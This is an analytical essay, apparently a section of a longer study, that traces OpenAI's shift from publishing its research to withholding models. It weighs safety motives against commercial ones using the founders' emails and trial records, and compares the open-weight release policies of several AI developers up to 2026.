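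3. What did shared staff, funders and board members change? A good answer would identify a decision that went differently because a particular person or grant was there, and explain why a likely replacement would not have had the same effect.
4. What do companies do when caution costs them money? The cost has to be one that managers could foresee, and large enough to matter to a business of that size.

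## Why OpenAI stopped releasing its models, 2015 to 2023

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. It declined to disclose even the size of GPT-4 when it launched the model in March 2023. Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company has since made public many of the emails in which the founders discussed openness, including some written years before OpenAI had anything to sell.

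The people who released these emails were trying to win a lawsuit. OpenAI published some of them in March 2024, after Musk had sued it for abandoning its mission. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reports that they showed Musk pushing his co-founders to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid looking hopeless beside Google and Facebook. Thousands more pages came out before the trial in spring 2026. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury did not rule on why OpenAI had become less open.

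### A promise with an exception

Sam Altman proposed the new laboratory to Musk by email in June 2015. It would use AI to empower individuals, which Altman thought was the safest version of the future, and its leaders would keep discussing which work to open-source and which to hold back. Musk agreed to all of it. On 20 November Altman added a firmer rule in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and researchers' contracts would refer to this requirement.

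Three weeks later, Altman and Musk sounded less guarded in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Both men presented this as a way to make AI safe, arguing that many people with powerful AI could together restrain the few who misused it, whereas nobody could restrain a sole owner.

The founders had therefore planned to withhold dangerous work before outsiders began to criticise OpenAI's openness. However, some of their fear of AI came from the AI-safety community. Both had read and publicly recommended *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where much of the early work on AI risk and longtermism took place. Musk recommended it in August 2014, when he called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. This is some support for the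 view that the movement influenced OpenAI, but many people outside the movement also read the book.

### "Should AI Be Open?"

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on his blog, Slate Star Codex, which was popular among rationalists. The essay opens with a parable set in 1920, in which a worried elite tries to stop any one country from monopolising the atomic bomb. Its physicists find a design that anyone can build from car parts, but that destroys half the world if the builder makes a mistake. They send the instructions to every household, and the whole world is destroyed within a week.

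The parable rests on an argument about a race between two developers. Dr Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control, and is willing to test his for as long as it takes. Dr Amoral only wants to finish first, and has the advantage because skipping the tests saves time. The best hope is that the most capable researchers all join Dr Good. But if Dr Good publishes his designs while he is still testing, Dr Amoral, or anyone else careless enough, can download them and switch on the AI without waiting for the tests.

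Alexander's argument depends on two assumptions. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to superhuman ability so quickly that there is no time for many AIs to balance one another. He also assumed that powerful AI would be difficult to control, since otherwise Dr Good's tests would be a waste of time. He conceded that if progress were slow and AI easy to control, OpenAI's plan would make sense, because the remaining question would be who owned the machines. He considered the harms OpenAI might be trying to prevent, such as a monopoly like Microsoft's or the rich having better AI, and found none comparable to extinction.

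Alexander worried much less about evil people using AI. He joked that if one of them managed to use a superintelligent AI, the right response would be to celebrate, because somebody would have learned to control one. OpenAI later justified its secrecy mainly by the danger of misuse, so it did not simply adopt his reasoning. Alexander ended by hoping that the company had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly, something Altman had proposed four weeks earlier.

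### The emails of 2 January 2016

On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email warning him about OpenAI. The sender wrote that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and might make the world more dangerous, and that Alexander's essay gave some of the reasons. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders within minutes. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied within an hour, and Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

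The versions of the email thread that became public in 2024 had the sender's name blacked out. OpenAI's lawyers put the thread in evidence at the trial on 30 April 2026, and the copy from the case in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) shows that the sender was Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, the laboratory that OpenAI's founders most wanted to rival.

Sutskever summarised Alexander's argument and added the condition that the unscrupulous developer would also need an overwhelming amount of hardware. He then wrote that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. For the time being, though, he considered sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for recruitment.

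This exchange is the best evidence in the record that fear of catastrophe shaped OpenAI's plans for secrecy, because Sutskever gave a safety reason in private, years before OpenAI had a product. But he may not have needed Alexander or Hassabis to persuade him, since the founders had already planned for exceptions and he answered within the hour. He could have reached the same view from his own beliefs about how powerful AI would become.

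The exchange is weaker evidence about effective altruism in particular. Alexander supported the movement, but his essay makes a rationalist's argument about AI, drawing on Bostrom, and has nothing to do with comparing charities. A competitor passed the essay on. Open Philanthropy did not make AI a major priority until that May.

Hassabis's motive is hard to determine. DeepMind could use whatever OpenAI published, which saved it work, but openness also helped OpenAI hire people DeepMind wanted. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff. Hassabis may also have meant what he wrote, since he had asked Google for an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014.

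TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concludes from Sutskever's reply that openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. That may be true of Sutskever, but Altman had also called widely distributed AI the safest future in a private email to Musk, where he had no recruits to win over. Still, the recruiting motive was strong. In February 2016 OpenAI was paying its founding researchers $275,000 a year, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. Freedom to publish was one of the few things a small non-profit could offer instead, so OpenAI's commercial interest in 2016 favoured openness.

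The AI-safety community had no agreed position on openness for OpenAI to adopt, so belonging to it did not by itself commit anyone to secrecy. Krakovna, in *Clopen AI* (2016), noted that members disagreed, and that many people had good reason to fear a few developers determining the values of a powerful AI. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term but thought its later effects were complex. A harsher essay from the rationalist community, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that OpenAI, by sharing its results, was helping others compete closely with DeepMind, and that some of them might care less about safety. Sutskever's plan to be open now and less open later was closest to Bostrom's position.

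### From the grant to the charter

OpenAI began to qualify its public position within months. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired* magazine. He wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the wording.

A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for giving OpenAI $30 million. It had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because keeping some breakthroughs secure might turn out to be important. OpenAI's more recent publications were consistent with this concern, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI. It listed Alexander's essay among its sources.

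The grant probably didn't cause the change, because OpenAI had already changed its position when the money came. Open Philanthropy's ideas could have reached OpenAI earlier through people with ties to both. According to the grant page, the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. But Amodei joined OpenAI in the middle of 2016, after Sutskever and Brockman had each written that full openness might be temporary. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the grant page before it was published, so the page may understate any remaining disagreement.

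By then the founders had begun to think about money. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, though he thought it could build artificial general intelligence with less than $10 billion of hardware. The founders negotiated for weeks over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. In September Sutskever and Brockman admitted in an email to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Brockman had asked in his diary what would take him to $1 billion. Asked about this under oath, he said the mission came first but the money "definitely mattered" (Heath, 2026, *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*).

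Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to run AI at Tesla, made a competitive argument against openness in an email to Musk on 31 January 2018. He wrote that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google on its budget, and that continuing to publish its research might only help Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Karpathy and Alexander both worried that a rival would use published work to get ahead, Karpathy because the rival had more money and Alexander because it would be careless.

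Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Sutskever and Brockman the next day. On 9 April OpenAI published its charter, a statement of the principles it would follow in working towards artificial general intelligence. OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It would share more of its work on safety, policy and standards instead. OpenAI did not give competition as a reason for publishing less in the charter.

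OpenAI's leaders knew of two reasons for secrecy and gave the public only the more respectable one, safety. An advocate of the incentives view could fairly call this a cover story prepared in advance. However, Sutskever had privately given the same reason in 2016, when publishing served OpenAI's commercial interest, so he had not invented it to protect sales. The charter also had no immediate effect, since OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model two months later.

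### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word in a text. Trained on about eight million web pages, it could continue a prompt for several paragraphs in passable prose. OpenAI had trained four sizes of the model but published only the smallest, and it withheld the training data and code. Its stated reason was that people might use the larger versions to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk.

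The announcement quoted the sentence in OpenAI's charter about publishing less. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. In the spring, it adopted a staged release.

| Date in 2019 | Number of weights in the published model | Other steps |
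|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Withheld the three larger models |
| May | 355 million | Gave selected researchers access to the two larger models |
| 20 August | 774 million | Reported on the first six months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Completed the release |

Several of the people responsible had documented ties to effective altruism or to the institutes it funded. Seven people wrote the announcement, including Dario and Daniela Amodei and Miles Brundage. Brundage had come from Bostrom's institute, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and member of Giving What We Can, co-wrote the August report on the release. But the seven also included Sutskever, the former journalist Jack Clark, and Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT for reasons unrelated to safety. Irene Solaiman, the lead author of the August report, later joined Hugging Face, whose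 business is hosting open models.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018 by Brundage and 25 co-authors, including Clark and Dario Amodei, recommended that researchers assess risks before publication in areas of special concern, and consider keeping some systems on central servers and licensing access to them. OpenAI did something close to the first with GPT-2 and to the second with GPT-3. A year after the report, Brundage, Clark and Amodei were in a position to carry out these measures, and two of them had come to the subject through the AI-safety community or had close links with the movement's main funder. The report is better evidence than their connections for the influence view's last link, from people to release policy, though no minutes show who argued for what, or whether anyone at OpenAI wanted to publish the full GPT-2 model at once.

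Many researchers thought OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2 model for publicity. OpenAI had briefed reporters before the announcement, and *The Guardian* ran a headline saying the text generator might be too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making it harder for others to reproduce the results. Karen Hao, who spent three days at OpenAI for a 2020 profile in *MIT Technology Review*, sat in on a meeting where the policy team discussed how to present the staged release as a success. Staff told her the decision had not been a stunt. They said they had debated it at length, and the consensus was that even if it was slightly excessive for GPT-2, it would set a precedent for more dangerous models.

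OpenAI was also raising money that winter, which gave it another reason to want attention. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted by Heath, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had dinner with Altman in November 2018 and then told his chief executive that OpenAI's new structure offered "a commercial vehicle" for making money from its inventions. OpenAI announced its profit-making arm on 11 March 2019, less than four weeks after GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Fear of misuse and a wish to impress investors would both have led OpenAI to publicise GPT-2's dangers, so the publicity is little help in telling the two motives apart.

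Withholding GPT-2 delayed others by about six months. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had made a copy and planned to release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, and argued that researchers should practise restraint on harmless models before somebody built a harmful one. His copy turned out to be weaker than the original. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduates of Brown University, published a full-sized replica trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They reasoned that if two people outside the industry could do this, so could anyone with bad intentions. OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

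When OpenAI published the largest model in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But in a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the largest model's articles at 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest model's at 6.72, so publishing the largest would add little to what was already available. The replica had also been online for more than two months without visible harm, which suggests that the model was too weak to help propagandists much. OpenAI had no way to know this in February, so the absence of misuse doesn't show that it was wrong to wait.

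On balance, the GPT-2 case favours the influence view, at least if that means influence by the AI-safety community. OpenAI did not sell GPT-2, and withholding it annoyed the researchers whom the company's openness was supposed to attract. A company protecting a future product would also have been unlikely to publish the whole model four months after Microsoft's investment, although by then the replica had removed most of the value of keeping it private. The best commercial explanation, that OpenAI wanted attention from investors, fits the announcement well but does not explain the nine months of tests and partnerships that followed.

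### Paid access to GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020. Two weeks later, the company began offering access through an API, which let customers' software send text to the model and receive an answer but never gave customers the weights.

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. It said the revenue would pay for its research, safety and policy work. It also said that such models were so expensive to run that only large companies could benefit from the weights, whereas the API would serve small ones too. Finally, it could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access.

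The argument about running costs explains why OpenAI offered an API but not why it withheld the weights. The model's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, about nine times the memory of the best AI chips on sale that spring, so few people could have run it at home. But OpenAI could have published the weights and also sold access, and small businesses would have been no worse off. The only reasons to keep the weights private were to make money and to prevent misuse.

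Safety concerns and commercial incentives were probably each strong enough to stop OpenAI from publishing GPT-3. People who had held back GPT-2, a model a hundredth of the size, for fear of spam were unlikely to publish GPT-3 at once. Microsoft had also invested on terms that included a licence to one OpenAI model, and in September 2020 it announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. According to the filing that Heath quotes, Microsoft's board had approved $2 billion in 2019 but invested only half of that, hoping to press OpenAI to commercialise its work. With such an investor, OpenAI was very unlikely to give away its first product, whatever its safety staff thought.

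OpenAI's later decisions are better evidence of its motives. It had released all of GPT-2 within nine months, once it saw little misuse and others had built comparable models. By July 2023, Meta's Llama 2 was free to download and at least as good as the original GPT-3, so keeping GPT-3's weights private no longer prevented much misuse. OpenAI still did not release them that year. Concern about misuse alone would have given it little reason to keep withholding them, but a company might also do so to protect its trade secrets and avoid creating a free competitor to its own products.

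The safety staff may have had more effect on how OpenAI sold GPT-3 than on the decision to sell it. The company admitted customers gradually, reviewed the software they built before it launched, and banned some uses. A firm that wanted to avoid scandals might have taken the same precautions, but the 2018 report had recommended controlled access before OpenAI had a product to protect.

### Openness as a weapon

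Documents from 2022 suggest that fear of the consequences of release was not the only reason OpenAI's leaders kept models private. On 1 October of that year, Altman told the board that he wanted to publish a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do so soon, before "Stability or someone else" did. Stability AI was a young British company that had just released a popular image generator with open weights. Altman said that publishing would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Willison (2026) reproduced the email when it became public through the trial.

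Sutskever was also thinking about the competition. In a text message that year, he worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, disliked rushing out a model within weeks because a rival was about to publish one. But she too thought releasing technology widely would help OpenAI set standards, keep its lead and reduce competition.

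GPT-3 was more than two years old, and people who feared future systems could reasonably think a model of its strength was safe to publish, so the plan does not show that anyone was reckless. But neither Altman's email nor the quoted messages mention a safety benefit from publishing, and both men treated openness as a way to weaken a competitor. Sutskever had called openness a recruiting aid in 2016, so in both years he judged it partly by how it helped OpenAI. The company did not carry out the plan at the time and published no new open-weight language model until 2025.

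### GPT-4

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. By then nobody expected it to publish the weights, but earlier papers had at least explained how the models worked. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the training method and how OpenAI had assembled the data. OpenAI gave two reasons: "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

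The next day Sutskever told *The Verge* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding details of GPT-4, though he expected this to change as models became capable of greater harm. GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to develop, he explained, and many companies wanted to do the same. He said OpenAI kept its training data secret for much the same reasons as the model's size.

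This admission is strong evidence for the incentives view, because a chief scientist who wanted to flatter his company would have put safety first. He also had a large financial interest in the company's success, with about $4 billion in vested shares by that November, according to Heath. The competitive reason also fits what OpenAI withheld. Someone who wants to misuse GPT-4 needs access to the model and gains little from knowing its size, while a rival engineer could use the number to plan a competing model. The safety argument for hiding such details, made in Alexander's essay, is that they help careless developers catch up, but in practice those developers may also be OpenAI's competitors.

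Sutskever's account of the past was less reliable. When asked why OpenAI had changed its mind about sharing its research, he said that it had been wrong and that open-sourcing an extremely powerful AI made no sense. OpenAI had changed what it did and what it told the public, but his email of January 2016 shows that he had thought from the start that AI this powerful should not be open-sourced.

Musk argued in his lawsuit that OpenAI kept GPT-4 secret for commercial reasons, not safety, according to The Decoder. He was in a poor position to complain. At the trial, William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, confronted him with emails in which the other founders discussed closing the technology or making money from it (Daily Sabah, *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits*, 2026). Musk replied that Altman and others had reassured him. Savitt also brought up the "Yup" and asked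 whether Musk's own AI company had open-sourced its advanced models. "No, but it will," Musk said, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

### Which reasons came first

OpenAI's founders had a safety reason for withholding technology in November 2015. A competitive reason first appears in the emails in January 2018, and the company first gave revenue as a reason in June 2020. To that extent, the view that conviction came first and business took over later is right.

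But OpenAI's self-interest also matched its policy from the beginning. In 2016 it benefited from publishing, because openness attracted researchers it could not otherwise afford. By 2020 it had a large investor and a product, and it benefited from secrecy. Sutskever's view of where openness should end hardly changed in those years, but the company's practice changed a great deal, in the direction that suited its business. A defender of the influence view could reply that Sutskever had always tied secrecy to the power of the models, which was also growing. Because the more powerful models were also the more valuable ones, the decisions to withhold GPT-3 and GPT-4 don't show which explanation is right.

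On three occasions, safety concerns and commercial incentives favoured different decisions, or came close to doing so. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 when it had no customers for it, which favours the safety explanation. It considered publishing a model as good as GPT-3 to hurt a rival, and it kept GPT-3 itself private after equally good models were freely available, both of which favour the commercial explanation. Without the AI-safety community, OpenAI would probably have published the whole of GPT-2 in February 2019 instead of November, and would probably still have sold GPT-3 and kept its weights private. Effective altruism accounts for only part of that nine-month delay, since Bostrom's book, a rationalist's essay and the founders' own fears all had an influence before the movement's money arrived.

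The GPT-2 decision may have continued to influence OpenAI after the delay ended. OpenAI's staff hoped to set a precedent, and when the company began to offer access to GPT-3 sixteen months later, its employees and the public had already heard a principled argument for keeping a model private. That could have made it easier to take and defend a profitable decision to keep GPT-3 private. Records of staff discussions before GPT-3's launch might show whether anyone relied on the precedent, or whether the agreement with Microsoft had already settled the question.

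## What companies without ties to the movement do with their models

OpenAI had both safety staff and commercial reasons for secrecy, so its records don't settle what it would have done without the staff. Companies that never employed many such people provide some evidence. The incentives view predicts that ties to the movement make no difference among companies with similar businesses and market positions. A company that makes its money selling access to a leading model would keep the weights private, while one that trails its competitors or makes its money elsewhere would often publish them. The influence view predicts that, among companies in similar positions, those with ties will withhold more and will continue to do so when it is no longer profitable, though some companies without ties may also withhold their models.

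The table compares eight developers. The second column lists publicly documented ties to effective altruism or the wider AI-safety community. "None known" may only mean that nobody has looked, especially for the Chinese companies.

| Developer | Ties | Main source of income | Release policy in 2023 | Release policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong, among founders, staff and early investors | Paid access, mostly for businesses | Paid access | Paid access; some models only for selected organisations |
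| OpenAI | Strong at first, weaker later | Subscriptions and paid access | Paid access | Paid access to the best models; weights of some weaker ones |
| Google DeepMind | Some, mostly on the DeepMind side | Google's advertising | Free chatbot and paid access | The same for Gemini; weights of the smaller Gemma models |
| Meta | Almost none | Advertising | Weights of its best models | Best model closed; weights of a weaker one |
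| xAI | Few, apart from Elon Musk's own fears about AI | Subscriptions and paid access; its owner SpaceX has other businesses | Access for paying users of X | Paid access to new models; weights of some old ones |
| Mistral | None known | Paid access and services for businesses | Weights of most models | Weights of its largest model; paid access and services |
| DeepSeek | None known | Its founder's hedge fund; cheap paid access | Weights | Weights |
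| Moonshot | None known | Investors, subscriptions and paid access | Closed chatbot | Weights, with conditions for large hosting firms |

In 2023 Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek published their models' weights, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their best models private. This is roughly the pattern to expect if effective altruism influenced these decisions. But Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek also had weaker models and earned little or nothing from selling access to them. Moonshot and xAI had few or no ties to the movement and still kept their models closed.

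### Why followers publish and leaders don't

A company that is behind has little to lose by publishing its model, because few customers would have paid for it anyway. It gets attention, recruits, and free improvements from outside developers, and it makes it harder for the leader to sell a similar model. The leader would have to give up its main income to get the same benefits. Fortune (2025) reported that this is why most leading laboratories keep their models private, and that Mark Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not depend on selling access.

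Some invented figures show why this makes the movement's influence hard to detect. Suppose publishing a model's weights brings any company benefits worth $200 million but costs it 70% of what it earns from selling the model. A company should then publish if it earns less than about $286 million from the model. If its founders fear misuse so much that they would forgo $100 million to avoid it, the threshold falls to about $143 million. Their fear changes the decision only if the model earns between those two amounts. A company with $10 billion in sales would keep its weights private whatever its founders believed, so the decisions of the biggest companies are the weakest evidence of the effect of belief.

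Changes within one company are therefore more informative than the table, provided that its ties stayed roughly constant while its market position changed.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI did and kept it from the public. Its research division, then separate from DeepMind, announced the conversational model LaMDA in May 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that two of the engineers behind LaMDA, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed Google to let the public use it and left to found Character.AI when they failed. In August 2022 Google opened a limited version to a small number of testers.

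Google's stated reason for not releasing a chatbot sooner was the risk to its reputation. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, told staff that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up if its chatbot gave wrong answers, according to CNBC. Google also dominated internet search, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have taken traffic from its most profitable advertisements. Yet Google announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in March. Bard ran on a smaller version of Google's LaMDA model and still gave wrong answers.

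Google's ties to the movement had not changed in those few months, but a rival now had a popular product. In February 2023 Dean also told his researchers that they could publish papers only after Google had turned the work into products, the *Washington Post* reported. OpenAI withheld the design of GPT-4 a month later. Two competitors with quite different histories became more secretive at almost the same time, which is good evidence that competition alone could have led OpenAI to withhold the design.

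LaMDA is less direct evidence about companies' policies on releasing model weights, because Google was deciding whether to offer a product at all. But it shows that a company can hold back a language model for well over a year without fearing a catastrophe.

### Meta from Llama to Muse

Meta has reversed its policy on releasing model weights while having almost no ties to the movement. In February 2023 it offered the first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone leaked the weights within days. That July it released Llama 2 to everyone except companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which needed Meta's permission. Few companies other than Meta's largest rivals have that many users. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, writes that the Llama models gave Meta influence over the industry even as rivals made more money by selling access to theirs.

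Zuckerberg became less enthusiastic about open-sourcing models in 2025. Developers criticised Llama 4 after its release that April, and Meta later admitted that it had raised the model's test scores by using specially tuned versions it never released, according to Fortune (2026). In June Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang to run a new laboratory. In July he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", in a letter quoted in ProductGeeks' *Meta is getting personal..again*.

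The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026, and Meta did not release its weights. In an interview reported in Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'* (2026), Wang said that the model had set off internal alerts about biological risks and that such risks are much harder to limit once the weights are public. People in the AI-safety community had made this argument for years, and Meta was now using it despite having almost no ties to them. Shortly before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had also reported a commercial reason, that Meta wanted to keep parts of its new models proprietary.

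Companies don't always publish their models when they are behind. Meta did not publish Muse Spark, even though Wang conceded that it was not in the same tier as the leading models. But Meta expected to catch up, and planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, up from $72.2 billion the year before. A company that hopes to lead soon may not want to show competitors how its models work.

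Four months later, on 10 August, Meta began publishing weights again with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg said he worried more about the concentration of power over AI than about any of the specific risks that others discussed, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Nolan suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum and win political support as America's answer to Chinese open models. But when Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

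On October 12 Meta launched Muse Wonder, a closed model that it sells, and on October 15 it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a good but less capable model, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports.

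If Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April because of biological risk, something must have reduced that risk by October. Meta gave the open version extra safety training and said it had passed the company's release criteria, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). But people who have the weights can undo such training cheaply. Chinese models of similar strength were also free to download by then, so releasing Muse Spark added less danger than it would have in April. Those models also made Muse Spark less valuable as a product, and Meta now had Muse Wonder to sell instead. Wang's safety concern may have been genuine, but Meta released the model as soon as doing so would lose it little business.

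### OpenAI, xAI and Mistral

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two language models called gpt-oss, its first such release since GPT-2. Sam Altman had told Reddit users in January, soon after DeepSeek's R1 became popular, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. At the launch, the company said it wanted the world to build on American models that reflect democratic values. The larger model performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper paid models. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was much better than either.

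The influence view can explain this release too, because many of OpenAI's safety staff had left by then. Safety work still affected how OpenAI published the models. The company postponed the release that summer for more tests, and its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, the model did not reach the level that OpenAI's policy classes as high risk. Other companies did much less checking before publishing. Özcan and colleagues pointed out that Meta released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral's framework covered filtering users' inputs but not testing for dangerous abilities. On this evidence, ties to the AI-safety community may affect how carefully a company tests an open model more than whether it publishes one.

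Musk's company xAI published the weights of its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024, less than three weeks after he sued OpenAI for abandoning openness. It published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. Musk has feared AI for longer than most executives have, but that has not made him consistently favour secrecy.

Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta and presented the company as a champion of open models. In February 2024, when it had a model it could plausibly rank just behind GPT-4 and a partnership with Microsoft to sell it, Mistral did not release the model's weights. It resumed publishing its largest models after the leading companies had moved further ahead. The latest, Large 4, is meant to compete with Chinese open models.

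### Moonshot's Kimi K3

Moonshot became well known in China in 2024 for its closed chatbot, Kimi. It then lost ground to DeepSeek, whose R1 model came out in January 2025, and turned to open releases that year. *Moonshot AI Joins Big Chinese Open Source Wave* explains that open releases let Chinese companies show their capabilities, attract developers and gain influence abroad, which also helps China resist American efforts to hold back its technology. Open models can also win over foreign businesses that would not send their data to a Chinese company, because they can run the models on their own servers.

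In July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and on the 27th it published the model's 2.8 trillion weights. No open model had come so close to the best closed ones since Meta's Llama 3 in 2024, although Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Tinycore Studios' *Kimi K3 promises a 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight release* (2026).

Moonshot can still earn money from K3. Under the licence for its previous line of models, K2, very successful products only had to display the name "Kimi K2". Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the new licence is stricter. A business that hosts models for others must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. On the day of the release, seven firms were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of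 them at Moonshot's own prices. If anyone could host the model on any terms, competition would probably push those prices down. Moonshot tightened its terms as its models came closer to the most capable ones available, and it had no ties to the movement when it issued either licence.

### Whether policy follows position

Market position explains most of these changes well. Google offered a chatbot once a rival had one, Mistral kept its best model closed when it was close to the leaders, and Moonshot released open models after falling behind. Muse Spark is the exception, unless Meta's ambitions count as part of its market position. Counting them is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any company's decision to keep a mediocre model private could be explained by its ambitions.

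Even given these cases, ties to the movement could have an effect. A company's commercial position could explain why its policy changes over time, while ties could explain a lasting difference between companies in the same position. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the best companies for testing this. All three keep their best models closed, but Google and OpenAI publish the weights of weaker ones, while Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model. In the summer of 2026, all three also had to state publicly their views on other companies' weights.

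### The open-weights dispute of 2026

K3's launch alarmed officials in Washington, who within days were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning policymakers about powerful open models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei stressed that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, while an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national system for evaluating new models quickly.

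On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM, Palantir and Marc Andreessen's firm a16z. They conceded that nobody can control weights after release, but argued that people defending against hackers need models as good as the hackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and defended distillation as a common and mostly legitimate technique.

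OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, did too, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026), and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed later. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Axios observed in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that Anthropic was now alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depended on.

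Anthropic published Amodei's answer on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and said Anthropic had never sought to ban open weights. He asked instead for tighter controls on sales of advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology it would help attackers more, because a capable model might help somebody make a pandemic virus quickly from common materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

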